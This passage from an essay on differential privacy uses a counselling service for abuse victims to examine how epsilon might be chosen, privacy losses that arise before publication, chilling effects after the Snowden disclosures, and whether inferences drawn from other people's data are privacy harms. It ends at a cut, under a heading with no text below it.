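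One of Cyffers's examples is less reassuring than she suggests. If people use randomised response to report their favourite among 3,790 emoji, 99.92% of the answers are wrong at ε = ln 3, the value for the two coins. ε has to be about 9.3 for the true answer to come up 75% of the time, as it does with the coins. Cyffers takes this to show that a large ε can be less alarming than it looks. But an emoji answer reveals much more than a coin-flip answer, as the larger ε suggests. It raises an observer's chance of guessing the truth from 1 in 3,790 to 75%, whereas a coin-flip answer raises it from 50% to 75%.

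Cyffers is probably right that ε is no harder to interpret than its rivals, and the new census policy supports her view. Nobody can say how much protection a coarsened table gives in terms that also apply to the next table. But being able to interpret ε does not solve the allocation problem. She compares ε to the accuracy of a classifier, which most users leave to experts because they can't judge how much accuracy a task requires. Experts can say how many tumours a screening program will miss, but their training doesn't tell them how many missed tumours are acceptable. Similarly, a statistician may know exactly what ε = 1 allows without knowing whether the woman should have to accept it.

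### A ceiling on the probability of harm

The service could choose ε without a price by deciding that its reports may add at most 1 in 1,000 to any client's chance of being found out by her family. If p is her chance of being found out when her record is left out of the data, then (e^ε − 1)p must be at most 0.001.

| Chance without her record | Largest ε | Average error of one count |
|---|---|---|
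| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 0.4 clients |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 1.4 clients |
| 1 in 100 | 0.095 | 10 clients |
| 1 in 5 | 0.005 | 200 clients |

To use this table, the service needs an estimate of p, which is hard to get and differs from client to client. If one client's mother already half suspects, protecting that client to this standard would make the counts worthless. The service could leave her out of the counts, but funders may most need to know about women in her position. The ceiling also has to cover every release from the same files, so each monthly report gets only a twelfth of the year's ε.

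The 1 in 1,000 need not be arbitrary. The service already accepts some risk that a client's family will find out, for example by seeing her in its waiting room. If its clients think that risk is reasonable, it could hold its reports to the same standard. Because the harm is the same in both cases, nobody has to compare it with money or anything else. This works only if the clients accepted the earlier risk freely, rather than putting up with it because they needed help.

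### A right that accuracy cannot outweigh

A right would protect the woman no matter how many people wanted better statistics. US law gives people a right of this kind by requiring the Census Bureau to keep their answers confidential, but it doesn't mention ε, so someone has to decide what value of ε would protect that right.

One way is to limit how confident an attacker can become that someone is in a dataset. Hsu and colleagues credit Lee and Clifton with working out how small ε must be to keep that confidence below a given threshold. Suppose the woman has a right not to have anyone conclude from the report that she was probably a client. If her employer starts with a 10% suspicion, his odds are 1 to 9, so keeping them from rising above even requires e^ε to be at most 9 and ε at most about 2.2. If he starts at 40%, ε can be at most about 0.4.

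Hsu and colleagues object that it may be harmless for others to know that someone took part in a study, but that is hardly true here. They also object that the attacker would usually have reached the same belief without her data, because his reasoning is post-processing of the study's output. The second objection is a good one when ε is small, but at ε = 2.2 he could be up to nine times as likely to reach that belief because of her record.

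The threshold is still a matter of judgement, since she could also lose a job over a 40% suspicion. A right to no added risk would require ε = 0. Rights are therefore more useful for ruling out extreme procedures, such as publishing one client's file at random, than for choosing between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.

### A vote

If clients vote on ε, they only have to say which value they prefer, and people seem to rank privacy losses more consistently than they price them. If each client has a favourite ε and likes other values less the further they are from it, the median favourite can't lose a majority vote against any other value.

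Suppose fifty clients favour ε = 2, while ten whose former partners are still looking for them favour 0.1. The median is 2, so the clients with less to fear would decide for the ten. The service could require a larger majority for a larger ε, but the fifty are already 83% of the voters. It could give the ten a veto, but that would amount to a right. Some clients may also have no preferred ε, if they can't say whether better statistics for other women are worth a slightly greater risk to themselves. Holding the vote could also expose clients, because the service would have to write to them.

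It is also unclear who should vote, because funders, future clients and taxpayers all have an interest in the counts but don't share the risk.

### Deliberation with the people in the data

Seeman and Susser recommend that experts and data subjects decide together, so that data subjects have some say in how large ε can be. In practice, the service might invite a few former clients to meet its statistician and its funders. Everyone there would need to see the privacy risks as clearly as the errors that the noise adds. The statistician could attack made-up files that resemble the real ones and show how often the attack succeeds at each ε, much as the Census Bureau attacked its own published tables.

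A discussion can also change what the service publishes, which a vote on ε cannot. Suppose the service plans three counts with a total ε of 0.6, so that each gets 0.2 and is off by five clients on average. The women may say that the count of clients who still see their abusers worries them most, and the funders may say they can manage without it. Dropping that count helps both groups without anyone putting a price on anything, because it removes the women's greatest worry and leaves 0.3 for each of the other two counts, which lowers their average error to 3.3 clients.

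Seeman and Susser warn that participatory projects often struggle with values such as accountability, and that distrust of experts can lead participants to disregard useful technical advice. In the census, data subjects and data users fought over who would control the settings. At the counselling service, the women most afraid of exposure are the least likely to come to a meeting, and those who do come may defer to the funders who keep the service open. Reversing the order used in fitness for use would help. The women would first agree on the largest ε they could accept, and the funders would then decide which counts to use it for. If the results were too noisy, the funders would have to ask for fewer counts or go back to the women and explain why they needed a larger ε.

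## Which felt losses arise before anything is published?

Suppose the former clients and the funders settle on ε = 0.1, and the service keeps to it. The analyst adds the noise in the last week of the year. By then other people have had the woman's history for months, and she may have experienced felt losses such as unease, shame or a sense of exposure at any point since the first phone call.

### From the first call to the report

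Before the service publishes anything, the woman tells a counsellor about the abuse, which may be a relief or something she soon regrets. The counsellor's notes create a file that exists even if nobody opens it. A supervisor may read it to check the counsellor's work. Later, an analyst uses it to count her case for a funder, a use she did not have in mind when she described the abuse to get help. Throughout this time, a hacker could copy the file, or her former partner's lawyer could ask a court for it in a custody dispute.

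In the central model, differential privacy limits only the loss that publication adds, since removing a client's row from the table doesn't make her counsellor forget what she said or delete her file from the server.

By a rough calculation, ε may matter little compared with how long the service keeps its files. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hacker copies the files and her family learns what hers contains. Over seven years of storage, that comes to about 7 in 1,000. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that her family hears about it from a friend. At ε = 0.1, a report can add about 0.1 in 1,000 to the risk from friends. Reducing ε to 0.01 would lower that risk by 0.09 in 1,000 but make each count wrong by an average of 100 clients. Deleting the files after a year would lower the risk from hackers by 6 in 1,000 without making the counts less accurate.

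The limit on publication also depends on what the service did earlier. Seeman and Susser point out that the guarantee assumes nobody used information about the people in the data to decide what to publish or how large ε should be. Suppose the analyst reads about the woman's forced marriage in the files and adds a count of forced marriages to the report. However much noise he puts on the number, a reader could guess from the heading that at least one client had been through it. If the service published exact figures from the same files before it adopted differential privacy, there may also be no finite ε that covers everything it has released. According to Seeman and Susser, many organisations have published exact figures before adopting it.

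### The responsibility problem

Anyone who applies the definition starts from an existing dataset, or at least from a decision about what it will contain, and works out how much risk a release would add. This calculation leaves out whether the service should have asked about forced marriage, whether it should hold the answers, and who decided which staff could see them. Seeman and Susser call this the responsibility problem, because blame for any harm can shift from the organisation that gathered the data to the people who use the results or the people who agreed to take part.

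They imagine a hospital where a technology company runs a differentially private system for studying a rare disease. A life insurer combines the published findings with spending data, works out who has the disease and raises those people's rates. The company replies that its system worked as intended. Similarly, if the woman complains that she never agreed to let an analyst read about her marriage, the counselling service can answer that ε was only 0.1, which is true but has nothing to do with her complaint.

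Seeman and Susser accept that how to release data safely is a good question, and that narrowing the problem makes proofs possible. But they worry that organisations will adopt differential privacy because it lets them look responsible while they go on collecting data as before. They cite interviews with people who have implemented it, which suggest that it does little to disrupt an organisation's daily work.

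That is some evidence that differential privacy doesn't reduce collection, but not that it stops people from arguing about collection. In the US census, at least, the arguments continued while the Census Bureau was preparing to use differential privacy for 2020. Opponents of a proposed citizenship question fought it up to the Supreme Court and kept it off the form. Many of them feared that the question would stop immigrants from filling in the form, and no choice of ε would have resolved that fear.

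### Control and access

Whether the woman has lost any privacy before publication depends partly on what privacy is. Control theorists hold that privacy is control over who knows what about you. Alan Westin's influential 1967 definition calls it people's claim to determine when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. Access theorists hold that you have privacy as long as others don't actually gain access to you or your information. Ruth Gavison wrote that someone has perfect privacy when he is "completely inaccessible to others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* mentions a counterexample to her view, in which a person who has fallen into a crevasse is inaccessible but hardly enjoys privacy.

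Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, describes a case that is awkward for the view that privacy is control over information. A man leaves his diary in a coffee shop and returns half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She says she kept it safe for him and didn't open it. He had no control over the diary for that half hour, but Macnish thinks he lost no privacy, and the man's relief suggests that he thinks so too. Some control theorists now agree. In their view, the control that matters is being the one who releases the information, and nobody released any from the closed diary.

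The two sides also disagree about the phone call. Julie Inness, a control theorist, says that someone who shows a friend a private letter has lost no privacy, because she has extended her privacy to include the friend. Macnish says that she has lost some privacy but gained intimacy, which is worth more. The table applies both theories to the woman, using Westin's definition of control.

| What happens | Privacy as others' lack of access | Privacy as control |
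|---|---|---|
| She tells the counsellor | She gives up some privacy willingly | No loss, because she chose to tell |
| The file sits unread | No loss yet | A loss if others decide who may open it |
| A supervisor reads it | A loss | A loss unless she agreed |
| The service reuses it for statistics | A loss if a person reads it, but not if only a program does | A loss unless she agreed |
| A hacker copies the files, or a court obtains them | A loss once somebody reads hers | A loss straight away |
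| The service publishes its counts | A loss if a reader learns something about her | A loss if a reader learns something she did not choose to reveal |

Macnish argues that collecting people's information can harm them even if no one reads it. He was writing about the American and British intelligence agencies, which had collected emails and phone records in bulk without reading most of them. In his view, people are right to feel vulnerable when someone else controls their information, because it has become more likely that someone will read it. They can't find out whether anyone has, so it is prudent to act as if someone had. He thinks this can do more harm than an actual violation of privacy.

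Macnish and Inness disagree mainly about what to call the woman's trouble when she lies awake. How she feels depends on what she believes about the file. She can worry for years about a file that nobody opens, or not worry at all because, like the victim of the unnoticed analyst, she doesn't know that people are reading it.

### Do people behave differently when they may be watched?

People who act as if someone has read their file may say less in the first place. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made this argument in 1983, when its ruling on a census law established a right to informational self-determination. It reasoned that people who don't know whether anyone is recording their unusual behaviour will try "not to attract attention by such behaviour", in the translation given in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025).

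Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 let researchers test whether surveillance changes people's behaviour even when nothing about them is published. Within a few days, millions of people learned that US intelligence agencies might be watching what they did online. The agencies had published nothing about them, so any change in their behaviour came from knowing they might be watched.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used Google Trends to follow searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%. People sharing the study on Twitter said that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. Google Trends gives only relative figures,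 and some people may have switched to another search engine.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, had actual counts of page views. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb", and followed their monthly traffic from January 2012 to August 2014. In all, the articles had 81 million views. Penney fitted the equation

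views = β₀ + β₁ · month + β₂ · after + β₃ · months since June 2013 + random error

where "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. β₂ therefore measures a sudden jump or fall, and β₃ measures a change in the trend.

Across all 48 articles, views suddenly fell by 995,085 a month, more than 30% of May's total, with no significant change in the trend. But two months were very unusual because fighting in Gaza had sent readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the sudden fall was just under 25%, and the trend reversed. Monthly views had been growing by 41,421 each month before the disclosures, and afterwards they shrank by 26,092 each month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by up to 15% in June 2013. Penney subtracts this, which leaves a fall of about 10%.

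The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's care but notes that he counted only desktop views, as readers were moving to phones. His comparison figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so a reader who switched from a laptop to a phone would drop out of the terrorism figures but still be counted in the comparison. The shift to phones could explain the slow decline after June better than the sudden fall. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have sent extra readers to articles on terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the fall look larger.

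The evidence for a lasting effect is therefore weaker than the evidence for a sudden one. Penney himself reports that Sören Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and the use of the anonymity browser Tor, found that new privacy habits "faded quickly". He also describes an experiment in which Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little chilling effect from the risk of embarrassing exposure online. However, the people who accepted that risk may already have been unusually inclined to conform.

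It is unclear how much of this applies to a counselling service, because the woman is more afraid of her family than of a spy agency, and her secret has nothing to do with terrorism. According to Priceonomics, Marthews and Tucker found that Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", although people in other countries did. A closer parallel is *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share a chatbot account and can see one another's conversations. Users who expected the others to look softened their wording and left out sensitive details. If the woman does the same with her counsellor, she may get worse advice.

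People also say they hold back online. Penney's *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a later book, cites a survey of over 2,200 American social media users taken a few months after the news that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles. Of those surveyed, 42% said the scandal had changed how they used Facebook, and 25% said they now censored their posts. These self-reports are weaker evidence than page views.

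Neither kind of study measures felt loss directly. A woman who feels exposed but calls anyway shows no change in behaviour. If another woman never calls because she is afraid of the file, she is in neither of the datasets that the definition compares, so no value of ε describes her loss, even though she may go without help for years.

### Keeping the answers from the service

The obvious technical solution is the local model, in which the service never holds the true survey answers. If the woman uses the two coins to answer, a supervisor, a hacker or a court will find only a "Yes" that may have come from a coin. The inequality now covers the stored answer as well as the report, so it limits several losses that the central model does not.

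The two-coin method makes the count less accurate, which matters most for small organisations. With n clients, the estimate is typically off by about 0.87 · √n. For 60 clients that is about seven women, which makes the estimate nearly useless if the true number is twelve. With Laplace noise at the same ε, the error would be about one. For a million phones, the two-coin error is about 870, which would hardly matter to a company the size of Apple.

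The coins also hide only her answers, so a stolen list of respondents would still show that she uses the service. Being asked can be painful too. If a volunteer in the waiting room hands her a clipboard with a question about whether a partner has ever hurt her, she has to think about it before she flips a coin. Seeman and Susser add that in the local model the organisation usually still chooses the questions, the mechanism and ε, so switching to that model may make little difference to the people who provide the data. The switch makes no difference to the counselling, because the counsellor still has to hear the truth.

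### Encryption and computing on the phone

Cryptography can avoid much of the loss of accuracy, and *Centering Policy and Practice* (Cummings and Sarathy, 2024) recommends combining it with differential privacy. One standard method is secret sharing. Suppose the woman's answer is yes, which her phone records as 1. The phone picks a random number from 0 to 9,999, say 6,204, and sends it to the service. The phone then sends 3,797 to a university, so that the two numbers add up to 10,001, whose last four digits are 0001, or 1. Each organisation has only a number that looks random. Each organisation adds up the numbers it has received from all the clients, and the last four digits of the two totals combined are the number of women who said yes.

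If each organisation adds some noise to its total first, the published count can be differentially private and almost as accurate as in the central model. Nobody learns the woman's answer unless the service and the university compare their lists. She has to trust that they won't, but that is easier than trusting everyone who works at the service.

Ordinary encryption of the files protects her less. It stops a thief who doesn't have the key, but the staff need the key for their work, and a court may be able to order the service to use it. The service could also keep the data on her phone and do the calculations there, so the staff never see it. But if she still lives with the man who hurts her, her phone may be the most dangerous place to keep the data, because he could find it there.

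None of these methods settles whether anyone should have asked the question. Suppose an employer uses secret sharing to ask its staff whether they have been abused at home, and learns only a noisy total, not anyone's answer. Many of the staff would still think it was none of the company's business. Or suppose a phone infers from a woman's messages that her partner is violent, and shows her advertisements for door locks without sending the information to anyone. She would probably be horrified, even though on an access theory she has lost no privacy, since no other person knows anything new.

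### Leaving collection to law and security

Defenders of differential privacy can reply that it was meant only for published statistics. Cummings and Sarathy say that it fits the aims of statistical disclosure limitation, the older field concerned with what published figures reveal about people. They list sharing data with third parties among the concerns outside its scope. They also want organisations to consider whether differential privacy suits their situation before they design anything. In one of their examples, a company collects health data from its users and gives statistics to insurers. Before adding noise, the company should find out whether this sharing fits what people expect of it at all. On this view, leaving out data collection is not a flaw in the definition.

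This is a good defence of the definition. If it also had to cover the counsellor's manner and the lock on the filing cabinet, nobody could prove much about it. But this doesn't excuse an organisation that describes its whole handling of data as differentially private when only its annual report is. Seeman and Susser would accept both points, since they mostly criticise such organisations.

The reply also works only if the law covers whatever the definition leaves out, and whether it does depends on where the woman lives. In the European Union, the GDPR restricts what personal data organisations may collect and how they may use it, and a well-founded fear of misuse after a breach can count as damage. In the United States, a federal court could reject a claim from a client distressed by a file that no outsider has seen, as the Supreme Court did with the claims of most class members in *TransUnion*.

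The service can act without waiting for a court. Its counsellors could mark a tally sheet with no names on it after each first session, so the analyst would have no reason to open her file. They could also destroy a client's file once the client has stopped coming and no law requires the service to keep it.

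## Is it a privacy harm to learn about someone from other people's data?

Deleting files protects only people who have files. Suppose the counselling service reports that most clients who moved house twice in a year were leaving a violent partner. A landlord who doesn't want abuse victims as tenants reads this, notices two recent moves in an applicant's rental history and turns her away. She has never contacted the service. She loses the flat even though the landlord reasoned badly, since the finding describes people who sought counselling rather than tenants in general.

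Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a report. The applicant has no record in the service's data, so its report can be differentially private no matter how much the landlord learns, or thinks he learns, about her.

### The smoker's premiums

The usual example is a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer knows that Mary smokes, reads the study and raises her premiums. According to Dwork, in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, the finding harms Mary but her participation does not. Dwork and Roth accept that the insurer knows more about a smoker after the study than before, but they deny that the study leaked his information, because it affects him the same way whether or not he took part. He may even benefit, if the finding persuades him to quit.

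Some invented figures show how little Mary's own record matters. Suppose the insurer put her risk of lung cancer at 5%, then raised it to 15% after a study of 1,000 smokers found that 150 of them developed it. If Mary was one of the 150, leaving her out would have given 149 out of 999, or 14.9%. Her record accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point of the increase, and the other 999 smokers' records account for the rest. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 would typically move the estimate by about one percentage point, which is enough to hide Mary's contribution but not the link between smoking and cancer.

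Differential privacy is designed to allow learning about someone from other people's data, since a medical study is useful only if its conclusions apply to people outside it. Dwork and Roth say that differential privacy does not "create privacy where none previously exists". They do not count it as a violation if a survey shows that a private trait correlates with a publicly visible one. The landlord makes the same kind of inference from house moves.

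### Why a stricter rule fails

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork (2006) proved that no useful database can meet this goal. In Dwork's example, a woman called Terry Gross wants to keep her height secret, but somebody knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If that person learns the average height of Lithuanian women from a database, they can work out her height, whether or not she is in the database.

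The proof extends this trick to any useful database:

1. A useful database gives some answers that its readers could not have predicted.
2. Anyone who already knows those answers can use them as a key to hide a secret. If the answer to some question is 4,182 and a woman lives at number 82, he can post a note saying that her house number is the database's answer minus 4,100.
3. The note is almost worthless to people without the database, but it gives her house number to anyone who can look up the answer.

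The rule still fails if noise is added to the answers. A cryptographic tool called a fuzzy extractor recovers the same key from slightly different answers, so the note can still work as long as the noisy answers are accurate enough to be useful.

Encryption achieves something like Dalenius's goal, because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. A published table can't separate the two, because someone reading it for research may also be snooping. In an example from Dwork and Roth, someone who believes that everyone has two left feet sees accurate statistics on feet and changes his mind about every individual he knows.

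So nobody can promise Mary that a useful study will teach insurers nothing about her. She may still have a complaint when they act on what they learn. The theorem rules out a promise that holds against every possible piece of background knowledge, including notes written specifically to leak a secret. A promise against particular kinds of knowledge may still be possible, and some later definitions for correlated data are meant to provide one.

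### Reaching people without identifying them

Seeman and Susser call the gap the network problem. Differential privacy deals with harm to individuals from their own records, but people can also be harmed by what others disclose. They cite Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who say that statistics can make people harder to identify without making them harder to "reach". American Express, for example, once cut a customer's credit limit because he shopped like people who had failed to pay their bills. Barocas and Karen Levy list several ways one person's data can implicate another. The two people may have social ties, be alike, or differ in a way that makes one of them stand out.

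In the hospital story from the previous section, the patients agreed to the study after hearing that it would not reveal sensitive information about their disease. When the life insurer raised their rates, they said they had suffered discrimination because of the disease and would have refused to take part if they had understood the risk. The technology company answered that the insurer could have drawn similar conclusions without the published results. It added that the insurer had predicted who would be expensive to insure, not who was ill, so healthy people might have paid more too.

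The company's first answer may be true, but differential privacy doesn't support it. The guarantee compares the study with the same study missing one patient, not with a world in which the hospital never ran it. If there were 200 patients and ε was 0.1, removing all of them could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. The patients could have prevented the finding only by acting together.

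This also weakens the usual remedy of asking each person for consent. When ε is small, including a patient's record hardly affects her, so withholding it hardly protects her. She can only decide about her own record, and the insurer can draw conclusions about her without it.

Theories of group privacy offer one way to account for complaints like this. Munch and Mainz explain in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* that some philosophers think a group can have privacy rights beyond those of its members. Suppose the counselling service reports that a third of its callers come from one small immigrant community, and people in the town start treating every woman from that community as a victim. No single record made the difference, so a right held by the community seems to fit the complaint better than one held by an individual caller. But it is unclear who could waive such a right.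 Some of the women may want the figure published because it would help fund a refuge, while others may dread the gossip. Networked and relational accounts, which Seeman and Susser also mention, start from the connections between people, so they avoid the question of who speaks for the group.

### A stranger, a twin and a trained model

The American Express case involved data about strangers who resembled the customer, but a relative's data can also expose someone, as can a model trained to guess a trait. Critics often discuss these cases together, although differential privacy limits different things in each.

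Differential privacy does not protect someone outside the dataset, such as the rejected tenant, because its guarantee covers only the records of the clients who supplied the pattern.

A relative's data can be much more revealing. Munch and Mainz imagine Peter, who takes a genetic test and posts online that he is predisposed to heart disease. His identical twin Carl is furious, because he took a similar test years ago and told nobody, for both their sakes. Anyone who reads Peter's post can learn about Carl without statistics, because the twins have the same genes. Differential privacy can't help once Peter has posted the result.

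Differential privacy could help if Peter had given his result to researchers who published only a noisy count of carriers. His result can change that count by one. If a reader already thinks there is a 10% chance that the twins are carriers, the published number can raise that to at most 15.5% at ε = 0.5. This limit also protects Carl, who isn't in the data. If both twins are in the data, their results can change the count by two, and the reader's estimate could reach 23.2%.

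The protection weakens as more records carry the same information. Suppose flu has spread through a women's refuge, and either all 40 residents have it or none do. A count at ε = 0.5 is off by two on average, so a published figure of 38 shows that everyone is ill, including any resident who refused a test. The twins and the smokers differ in how many records carry the information. Carl's secret is in one or two, so noise can hide it, but the link between smoking and cancer is in thousands, and noise that hid it would make the study pointless.

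When a developer trains a model with differential privacy, the guarantee covers only the people whose data was used for training. Suppose an employer buys such a model to guess from job applicants' public posts whether they are depressed. The guarantee doesn't cover the applicants, because their posts go in only when the employer runs the model, and nobody adds noise at that point.

Even if the applicant's posts were in the training data, the guarantee would be little comfort. Suppose that training with her posts had a 90% chance of producing a model that flags her as depressed. At ε = 0.1, leaving her posts out could raise the chance of a model that doesn't flag her from 10% to at most 11.1%, so the chance of a model that flags her would still be at least 88.9%.

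Models also find patterns that people would not notice. Munch and Mainz cite research that predicted people's politics from their cars and their sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Mary can guess what an insurer will conclude from her smoking, but few drivers expect their choice of car to reveal how they vote.

### May people infer whatever they can?

In 2014 the Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user if somebody seemed to be going through a tough time. The charity did not tell those people or ask their permission. It said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. A petition against the app appeared within a couple of days, and nine days after the launch the charity took it offline for good.

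A respectable philosophical argument supports the Samaritans. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that someone who leaves a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it has waived her right that they not look, even if she left it there by accident. By the same reasoning, she would also have waived any right over what visitors can work out from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reply that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. If your neighbours argue loudly about something very personal with the windows open, you may not be able to avoid hearing them, but you still shouldn't listen closely or repeat what they say.

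They apply this to inference with the case of Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. She doesn't realise that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare disorder, which she has kept secret. A researcher, Brian, works out the diagnosis and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think Brian violates her right to privacy, because she meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis. They accept the awkward consequence that Sherlock Holmes would infringe her right if he met her at a party and tried to deduce the disorder from her stories, even before he told anyone.

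They qualify this view in several ways. People can't help drawing some inferences, and an infringement can be justified, as when a family learns that somebody has lost her job and helps her. The duty also covers only information that an observer has reason to think the person wanted to keep private. On this view, Mary probably has no complaint about what her insurer infers today, because everyone knows what smoking does. The first smokers whose insurers read the research may have had a complaint, if they had mentioned their smoking without knowing what it would reveal.

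Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view, that drawing an inference from legitimately obtained information never violates anyone's right to privacy. In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this means his kidneys have failed. Tom infers the kidney failure from what Smith said and what he already knew about medicine. Mainz argues that if each step was legitimate, the result must be too, and that otherwise having a thought could violate someone's rights. The principle does not apply to someone who tricked Smith into mentioning the dialysis.

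Tom's case doesn't settle the question, because he could hardly help drawing his conclusion, and Rumbold and Wilson make an exception for that. A better test is Mainz's other example, in which a data scientist called Tim trains a model to find out how his neighbour Jones votes. Jones doesn't want Tim to know, but he has often boasted to Tim about owning a pickup truck, which turns out to be a strong clue. Mainz thinks Tim doesn't violate Jones's right. That would be harder to accept if Tim had set out to learn whether Jones had been abused as a child. The point about thoughts does little to defend Tim, because he also acted, by gathering data and training a model. Mainz's argument therefore depends on the claim that when Jones waived his right over facts about the truck, he also waived it over everything they imply, which Rumbold and Wilson deny.

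Neither side has to blame the people who supplied the data. Munch and Mainz argue that a right can impose duties on people only if they can, in principle, find out the facts those duties depend on. A driver who answers a survey about cars and voting cannot tell whose politics her answer will help to expose, so she does not wrong Jones. By the same argument, the smokers who joined the study did not wrong Mary. Peter, however, knew whom his post would expose, and Munch and Mainz allow that identical twins may be a special case. The counselling service can also foresee trouble better than its clients can, because it sees the whole report before anyone else.

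### What 400 students feared

In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) asked 400 college and university students what harm might follow when AI infers things about people. Each student answered about either software that predicts which students will drop out of a course or software that picks job candidates. The software might infer six kinds of information: demographics, personality, emotional state, motivation, creativity and problem-solving ability, and physical or cognitive impairment.

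For each kind, students rated fourteen possible harms from −2 (strongly disagree that it would occur) to 2 (strongly agree). Five concerned the quality of the decision: bias, inaccuracy, inconsistency, unreliable evidence and wrong inferences. The other nine were invasion of privacy, loss of autonomy, stereotyping, unethical treatment, defamation, harassment, manipulation, stress and the use of traits that people can't control.

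Students expected nearly all of these harms when software used demographics, emotional state or impairment. They thought using motivation or problem-solving ability would be harmful when predicting dropouts but not when hiring. For most kinds of information, they were more worried about what the software would do than about whether the information was private. When the software used demographics to predict dropouts, for instance, women's average rating was 1.26 for stereotyping and 0.55 for invasion of privacy. Men's averages were 0.87 and 0.15.

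Gajavalli and colleagues take this as evidence that using information can cause privacy harms even if people don't regard the information as private. They also report that the fourteen ratings rose and fell together, and that a single factor, which they call privacy harm, explains 50% to 66% of the variation. But all the statements the students rated described something bad. Anyone who distrusts this kind of software would tend to agree with most of them, so the factor might be general distrust. Inconsistent decisions would also be a fault in a human recruiter who knew nothing private about anyone.

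Gajavalli and colleagues also applied the list to 36 real incidents involving AI in schools and workplaces. They found at least one of the harms in 35 incidents, but tagged only 12 as invasions of privacy. This shows that the list is broad, but a list that includes bias, inaccuracy and stress would fit most stories about software going wrong.

The survey is good evidence that students worry about these systems, though all the respondents came from one online recruitment platform. The differences between groups of students are less certain, because a few of those reported as significant have p-values of 0.09 or 0.10. The survey also had no question about whether it mattered whose data the software had learned from, so it can't show whether people mind a guess based on strangers' records more than one based only on their own. Gajavalli and colleagues themselves point out that a hiring system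 trained with differential privacy could still learn job candidates' secrets.

### Is the problem privacy or unfair treatment?

Defenders of differential privacy reply that it was never meant to prevent harms like these. The students' ratings give them some support, since complaints about stereotyping and bias sound like complaints about unfair treatment. If unfair treatment is the real problem, the remedy is a law about how insurers, landlords and employers may treat people.

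This seems right about Mary. A legislature could let everyone know that smoking causes cancer and still forbid insurers to charge smokers more. It could also decide that the higher premium is fair. Either way, suppressing the study would be a bad solution, because smokers would lose the warning.

It works less well for the rejected tenant. Even if the law forbids landlords to turn away abuse victims, hers can say he wanted somebody who would stay longer. The technology company in the hospital story gave a similar excuse when it said the insurer had predicted costs rather than illness. The tenant may never find out why the landlord refused her, but a landlord who doesn't know about the abuse can't hold it against her. Schneider's *Analogous Wrongs* agrees that privacy can guard against discrimination under certain conditions, but warns that relying on it may put extra burdens on people already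 at risk. The tenant, for example, would have to hide where she had lived.

Fair-treatment laws also don't cover losses in which nobody makes an unfair decision. A friend who got an alert from Radar might have sent a kind message, and the person who wrote the tweets might still have hated being found out. Or suppose a mother reads a magazine article on the signs of abuse and correctly guesses what happened to her daughter. The daughter has lost the same secret as if the counselling service had leaked it. She has lost some privacy, even though the evidence came from other women's lives. But the magazine has not wronged her, and the same article may prompt another mother to offer help that her daughter badly wants. Dwork and Roth have good reason not to hold such losses against a study, as long as nobody takes the guarantee of differential privacy to mean that they don't occur.

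A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2018) falls between privacy law and discrimination law. Under a "right to reasonable inferences", an organisation would have to justify a high-risk inference about someone before drawing it, and explain why the data were relevant. An inference is high-risk if it is hard to verify and either invades privacy or damages a reputation. The landlord would fail this test, because a fact about counselling clients is weak evidence about tenants in general. The right might give less protection to someone whose secret a model predicts correctly, because an accurate model's inferences are easier to justify than a careless landlord's.

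The counselling service could also leave house moves out of its report, but housing charities would then lose a sign that might help them find women who need a refuge. Lowering ε would not avoid this trade-off, because enough noise to hide the pattern from the landlord would also hide it from the charities.

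## Can other formal definitions capture what differential privacy leaves out?

Differential privacy does not limit what a landlord infers from other women's records, or who reads a client's file before the counselling service publishes anything. It also does not account for how much a fact matters, so a count of clients who drink tea and a count of clients who still see their abusers can be released with the same ε. Other formal definitions fill some of these gaps, but each requires someone to specify more than differential privacy does.

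| Approach | What it can take into account | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual integrity | Whether information should have reached this person at all | The norms of the setting |
| Pufferfish privacy | Secrets that housemates, relatives or a whole group have in common | A list of secrets, and assumptions about what attackers believe |
| Gain functions | How much each disclosure matters | A number for each outcome |
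| Deletion as control | What an organisation keeps after someone asks it to delete her data | A decision about what the request should undo |

### Norms for each setting

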